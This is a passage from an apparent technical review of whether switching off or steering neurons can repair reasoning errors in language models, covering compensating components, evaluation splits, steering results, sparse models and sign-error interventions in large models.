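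Later neurons can undo a repair. Suppose "11" leads "8" by 1.5, an error neuron adds 1.8 to the score of "11", and a later neuron always subtracts a third of what the error neuron adds. Removing the 1.8 alone would reverse the answer, but switching off the error neuron also ends the subtraction of 0.6, so the lead falls by only 1.2 and "11" stays ahead by 0.3.

Ahmad and colleagues found many neurons and other components that behave like this. They set the neurons that carry the true-or-false judgement to different strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about the answer, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

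$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components "counterweights". They oppose the main neurons even in the unmodified model, and oppose them less as the main signal shrinks. The researchers saw the same response in the base models the chat versions were trained from, so neurons found in one version of a model may be worth trying in another.

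The scale also shows why zeroing a neuron can have different effects on different questions. If its activation is 3 for one answer and −3 for the other, zero is halfway between them and removes the information that distinguishes the answers. If the activations are 3 and 1, zero corresponds to a $\lambda$ of −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for the opposite answer.

Other compensating components seem to do little until something else fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write "Mary". The right name originally had a lead of 2.57, and removing these heads reduced it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

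To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head, once with the three main heads on and once with them off, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A backup head ranked above an irrelevant one 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Someone whose neuron repair fails could likewise leave the suspected neurons off and look for others that have become more important.

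### How does this compare with fixing a bug in a program?

Imagine a program that makes the decimal error. It splits each number at the point and compares the parts as whole numbers, using this line of Python:

`key = (int(whole), int(fraction))`

A programmer can correct it by filling up the part after the point with zeros:

`key = (int(whole), int(fraction.ljust(10, "0")))`

The program now treats 9.8 as 9.8000000000, which is larger than 9.1100000000. Anyone who knows Python can read the change. It works for all positive numbers with up to ten decimal places because adding zeros after the last decimal place doesn't change a number's value, and numbers with equally many decimal places can be compared digit by digit. The programmer would then add 9.8 and 9.11 to the regression tests, which are questions with known answers that developers rerun after every change. If another part of the program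 compares software versions, the fix doesn't affect it.

The repeated-word repair comes closest to this. It is a short program that overwrites one neuron's value after the first token, and a proof shows why long repetitions cause errors. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the repaired model will repeat the word correctly, and the five benchmarks used as regression tests measured only overall accuracy.

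The digit-1 repair is interpretable in a narrower sense, because we can calculate which digit each neuron favours. We have no reason to expect it to work on every question, since removing a preference for 1 doesn't make the model favour the right digit. Its regression results are the most informative, with separate figures for corrected answers and net change in accuracy.

Transluce's decimal repair can be described with a readable search phrase, "bible verses", but the labels behind it are unreliable, and no argument shows that the repair should work for all decimals. Transluce also published no test of what else the repair changed. The counting repair is even less well understood, because it replaced the output of a whole block whose function nobody has explained.

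The gender repair has a readable list of features and a plausible reason to work, since gender doesn't determine a person's job. That reason wasn't enough, though, because removing the features damaged Gemma's ability to recognise professions, and the classifier needed retraining to recover.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an explanation should predict what happens under new conditions before anyone uses it to justify an intervention. Two explanations can fit the existing results equally well but call for different repairs.

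### A test that separates finding from judging

A fair test needs one set of questions to find the neurons and another to judge the repair. Splitting the questions at random isn't enough, because each of the 16 pairs of endings in Transluce's test appears 80 times, so both halves would almost certainly contain all 16.

It would be better to split the endings themselves. There are nine one-digit endings and 90 two-digit endings. If we reserve a random third of each for judging, the 810 pairs divide as follows:

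$$\underbrace{6 \times 60}_{\text{finding: }360} + \underbrace{3 \times 30}_{\text{judging: }90} + \underbrace{6 \times 30 + 3 \times 60}_{\text{left out: }360} = 810$$

We leave out pairs that combine a reserved ending with one that isn't reserved, as well as equal pairs such as 9.1 and 9.10. We make sure that both remaining sets contain many pairs in which the longer number is larger. The whole numbers before the decimal point should also differ between the sets.

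The experimenters then make every choice using only the finding set, including the search phrase, the number of neurons and the value they set them to. Before looking at the judging set, they write down what their explanation predicts for each of the four steps. They run the judging questions only once.

The judging set should also contain new wordings, subtraction problems, and questions about verses and versions that the model answered correctly before the repair. For each group, the experimenters should report separately how many answers the repair corrected and how many it spoiled. They should also compare the repair with a crude alternative that adds a fixed amount to the score of the shorter number. If the alternative does equally well, the neurons probably contributed only a bias.

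The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition on olympiad mathematics, has several of these safeguards. Entrants must use a model's internals to predict whether it will still answer a problem correctly after the problem is changed. The organisers write solutions as short programs, so they can change the numbers and calculate the new answers automatically. They also keep 30 test problems secret and limit the number of submissions.

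In trials before the competition, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If robust answers are this hard to recognise from a model's internals, we should be equally cautious about judging a repair by the labels of the neurons it switches off.

To test whether a repair carries over to other models, the experimenters should run the same procedure from the beginning on each one, using the finding set to choose that model's neurons and the judging set to score the repair. They should choose the models in advance and report the ones where the repair fails.

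## How many reasoning errors can be repaired this way?

No published study appears to have counted how many reasoning errors can be repaired by switching off neurons. A count would require drawing a broad sample of reasoning errors, searching equally hard for neurons to switch off for each kind of error, and testing every repair on new questions. The closest experiments change neurons in other ways. On errors of mixed kinds, they usually corrected about a tenth or fewer, except when the researchers built the right answer into the change.

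### Why published repairs don't give us the rate

Researchers have little reason to write up an error they failed to repair. Suppose they try to repair 200 errors, succeed with 10, and publish all 10 successes but only 2 of the failures. Readers will see 10 repairs in 12 attempts, although the true rate is 5%.

The errors that researchers choose to study are also unusual. The decimal error became famous because the question is short and the wrong answer is obvious. These properties also make the error easy to study, since a single token separates the right answer from the wrong one. If a model misreads a word problem or skips a case in a proof, there may be no such token, and it is then unclear how to define a neuron's contribution to the error.

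The rate also depends on what counts as a repair. Far more errors would count as repaired if switching off neurons only had to correct one answer than if it had to raise accuracy on new questions.

### Changing neurons for whatever the model gets wrong

In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) ran three code-writing models on three sets of programming tasks and tried to correct every token that differed from the reference solution. For comparison, they included an older method that doubles the activations of a few neurons chosen by attribution. In StarCoder2-3B, the older method raised the share of matching tokens in Python code from 81.0% to 82.8%, a net correction of 9% of the errors. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the net correction ranged from 5% to 11%.

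The paper's own method did much better, with a net correction of 30% to 78%. It usually rewrites the weights of a single neuron to push the model away from the wrong token and towards the right one. But this requires knowing the right token in advance, so the result mostly shows how easy it is to insert a known answer. Also, many of the errors were probably failures to recall a command, which have little to do with reasoning.

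Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, worked on mathematics and programming problems without supplying the answers. For about 15 practice problems per test, they collected pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Each neuron $i$ got a score:

$$S_i = \text{average over pairs of } \left(\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{right}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

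where $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's average activation over a whole solution. They kept only neurons whose average was positive in right solutions and negative in wrong ones, or the reverse, and chose the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the total. As the model writes, their program adds a fraction of $S_i$ to each of these neurons at every token. A separate classifier reads the model's activations on the question and turns the steering on only if it expects a wrong answer.

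The activations do contain some information about whether a solution is right. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on a solution's last token ranked a random right solution above a random wrong one 76% of the time on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Steering the same model gave these results:

| Test | Problems | Right before | Right after | Net share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
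| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 12 | 23% |
| Other AIME problems | 150 | 71 | 79 | 10% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 424 | 432 | 11% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 | 6% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 378 | 260 | 273 | 11% |

Dong and colleagues emphasise gains of over 13 percentage points on the first two tests, each of which amounts to only three more problems solved. Changing the prompt had effects of a similar size. Without "Let's think step by step", the unsteered model solved four fewer problems on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025.

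The larger tests are more informative, and on those the method corrected a net 6% to 11% of errors. Dong and colleagues searched for the best steering strength, and if they used the test problems to do so, these gains are inflated. They also tested a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length, letting it pick tokens at random, as chatbots do, and running each test four times. Steering then added one right answer out of 92 on AIME 2024 and one out of 88 on AIME 2025.

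This method raises some activations and lowers others, so it can do things that switching neurons off can't. Its results are still the best indication we have of how many mixed reasoning errors can be corrected by adjusting a small set of neurons.

### Small sets of neurons that control an answer

The case for optimism is stronger if we look at how few neurons some abilities need. Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" and compared the scores of two verb forms, here "does" and "do". They ranked neurons with a form of attribution that treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, so that one pass backwards through the network is enough to score every neuron. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference remained:

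$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{kept}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model favors the right verb form over the wrong one. With about 100 neurons kept, the model still mostly chose the right form, and with about 200, faithfulness was close to 1. These counts include a neuron once for each token position where it matters.

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires finding the state first. They used attribution to pick out 257 neurons for this question, then selected 23 with informative labels and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital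 of a different state.

Changing the strength of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions that asked for the capital. If a model named the capital when asked for the state, that neuron would be a natural candidate to switch off. But Arora and colleagues turned right answers into wrong ones, which is easier than the reverse because a chain of reasoning fails if any necessary step is missing, while repairing one step works only if all the others are already in place.

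### Arithmetic as thousands of rules of thumb

Other abilities depend on many more neurons. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226-68=". They used activation patching to find the most important neurons, and 200 in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. They could describe 91% of these 3,200 neurons with simple rules. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The model answers 158 because many such neurons each raise that number's score slightly.

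Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the questions that rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules were usually enough to produce the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the score of the right answer. The errors therefore don't seem to come from missing rules, which switching neurons off couldn't supply. Nikankin and colleagues still suspect that better arithmetic will require changes to training or architecture rather than steering.

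Their comparison measured only the support for the right answer, so it doesn't rule out repairs by suppression. A few neurons might still put some wrong answers ahead, but it would be hard to switch those neurons off safely. Suppose the model answers 168 when the right answer is 158. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises both scores, so switching it off barely affects the choice. We would need to switch off the neurons that favour 168 over 158, and some of them probably help the model correctly answer 168 to 236 − 68.

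If the model lacks the necessary computation, a repair has to add it. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) does this by adding a neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake and training it to fire only on that mistake. This can correct a known wrong answer, but it isn't designed to teach the model a general method.

### How many neurons can we safely remove?

Switching off a few units can disable a model, which seems like a strong argument against switching neurons off to repair errors. Qin and colleagues found sets of 3 to 45 units that have this effect in all 21 models they tested. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, switching off three units reduced scores on seven benchmarks to zero.

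Switching off neurons to repair errors is less dangerous than this suggests. Most of the critical units seem to be entries in a feed-forward layer's output, to which all of the layer's neurons contribute, rather than individual neurons. When Qin and colleagues switched off the 10 highest-ranked units in an earlier part of the feed-forward layers, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 13.5 to 16.5. Switching off 1,000 units raised it to about 500.

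A more serious problem with repairing many errors is that damage can depend on which units are switched off together. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four critical units. Its perplexity was 17.9 originally, at most 24.9 with any three of them off, and 1.6 million with all four off. Two repairs could each pass a test for side effects and still do serious damage together. With 100 repairs there are 4,950 pairs to check, and some damage may appear only when three or more repairs are combined.

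Polysemantic neurons add to the cost of each repair, unless it acts only at certain tokens, as the digit-1 repair did.

### Training models with fewer connections

One way to make repairs safer would be to train models whose parts have fewer functions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. Only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models, so each neuron was connected to few other parts of the network.

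On 20 simple tasks, a sparse model needed about one-sixteenth as many connections as an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The four main components the sparse model used for this task, two of them neurons, had only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used nine of these. Before changing a component, someone could inspect the other 32 connections to see what else might be affected.

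In another task, the cause of an error is well understood, but switching something off can't repair it. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. In a long list the average becomes too small, so the model closes one bracket when it should close two. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and found that ordinary models of similar ability make it too. The same attention head dilutes the signal and counts the brackets, so switching it off would also remove the counting. The model needs a different calculation, such as a sum instead of an average.

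Sparse models also need far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Some units in sparse models are still polysemantic. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

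Sparse models might still help repair ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with small networks that translate between their internal states. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type. This is only a first step, because the model was tiny and the edit changed a correct answer instead of fixing a wrong one.

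### Larger models and longer answers

Most repair experiments used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) tested five models with 14 to 72 billion. It studied solutions in which the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The problems were 4×4 determinants and integration by parts.

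With the logit lens, they found that the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. They then subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream at several late layers. This is broader than switching off a few neurons. The table gives the share of minus signs that changed:

| Model | Determinants, wrong signs | Determinants, right signs | Integration, wrong signs | Integration, right signs |
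|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 37% | 0% |

A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs, so the effect is specific to the direction. But in most cases the intervention removed minus signs whether they were right or wrong. If a share $e$ of the minus signs are wrong, and the intervention corrects a share $f$ of those and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones, it helps overall only if

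$$e f > (1-e)\, b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e > \frac{b}{f+b}$$

On determinants, about 60% of Qwen's minus signs would have to be wrong. The exception is Qwen on integration, where the intervention corrected 13 of 35 wrong signs and spoiled none of the right ones. The right signs may have had larger leads. This kind of repair can therefore work in a large model, but it failed almost completely in Phi-4, where the wrong sign appears just as late.

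These figures allow a very rough estimate for one kind of error. In LinAlg-Bench, an earlier benchmark that the determinant problems come from, 270 of 1,156 failures (23%) were sign errors. About 68% of the sign errors that Agarwal and colleagues collected were wrong minus signs, and the intervention changed 3% to 39% of those in determinants. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.5% to 6% of all failures, before subtracting the right answers the intervention would spoil. The estimate is good only to an order of magnitude because the benchmark used different models and more tasks. Repairs for other kinds of error could add to it.

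Long answers make repairs harder. Agarwal and colleagues mostly replayed each model's solution and measured the change at a single sign. When they let the models write freely with a strong intervention, the solutions often ended without a readable final answer. Those solutions were about 1,000 to 1,500 tokens long, while Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 7,600 words per problem on the larger AIME test. If a repair has a 0.1% chance of spoiling each of 1,000 important steps, it will spoil at least one 63% of the time. A model that checks its work may catch some of these mistakes, but it might also have caught the original error without the repair.

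Side effects also matter more in more accurate models. By the formula above, to improve accuracy overall, a repair to a model that is right 90% of the time must correct errors at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right answers. At 99% accuracy, it must correct them at more than 99 times that rate. The most capable models of 2026 therefore seem less suitable for such repairs than the small models in these experiments, at least on tasks they already do well. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what we understand about them may widen as models grow.

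### Which errors could switching off neurons repair?

We can derive the requirements from the model's scores. Let $L$ be the wrong answer's lead over the right one, and let $c$ be the amount by which this lead falls when we switch off a set of neurons, including any reaction from later layers. On questions the model already gets right, let $M$ be the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and $d$ the amount by which the same change lowers it. The repair works if

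$$c > L \ \text{ on most of the errors} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d < M \ \text{ on nearly all right answers}$$

and if no third answer overtakes the right one.

$c$ can exceed $L$ only if the model can already produce the right answer and something we can switch off is blocking it. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found that some models have late layers that always push towards minus, but found none that always push towards plus. Their method therefore had nothing to remove in the 32% of sign errors where the model wrongly wrote plus.

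The push towards the wrong answer must also come from only a few neurons, and later layers must not compensate when those neurons are switched off. Phi-4's sign errors in determinants don't meet these conditions. The wrong signs had a median lead of 17.8, and replacing the outputs of the 15 feed-forward layers that contributed most with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.34.

The condition on $d$ requires neurons that do little on questions the model gets right. Neurons that implement a general rule for arithmetic will rarely qualify, because the rule is useful on other questions. A neuron that responds to something irrelevant to the task is more likely to qualify.

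The same neurons also have to cause errors on many questions, or each error would need its own search. And we have to find those neurons without already knowing the answer to the question we want to correct.

An error is most likely to meet all of these conditions when a strong habit overrides a computation the model can do. The decimal error may be such a case, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picks 9.8 over 9.11 when the prompt ends in "Answer:". Measuring $c$ and $d$ for the 500 Bible-verse neurons would show whether it is.
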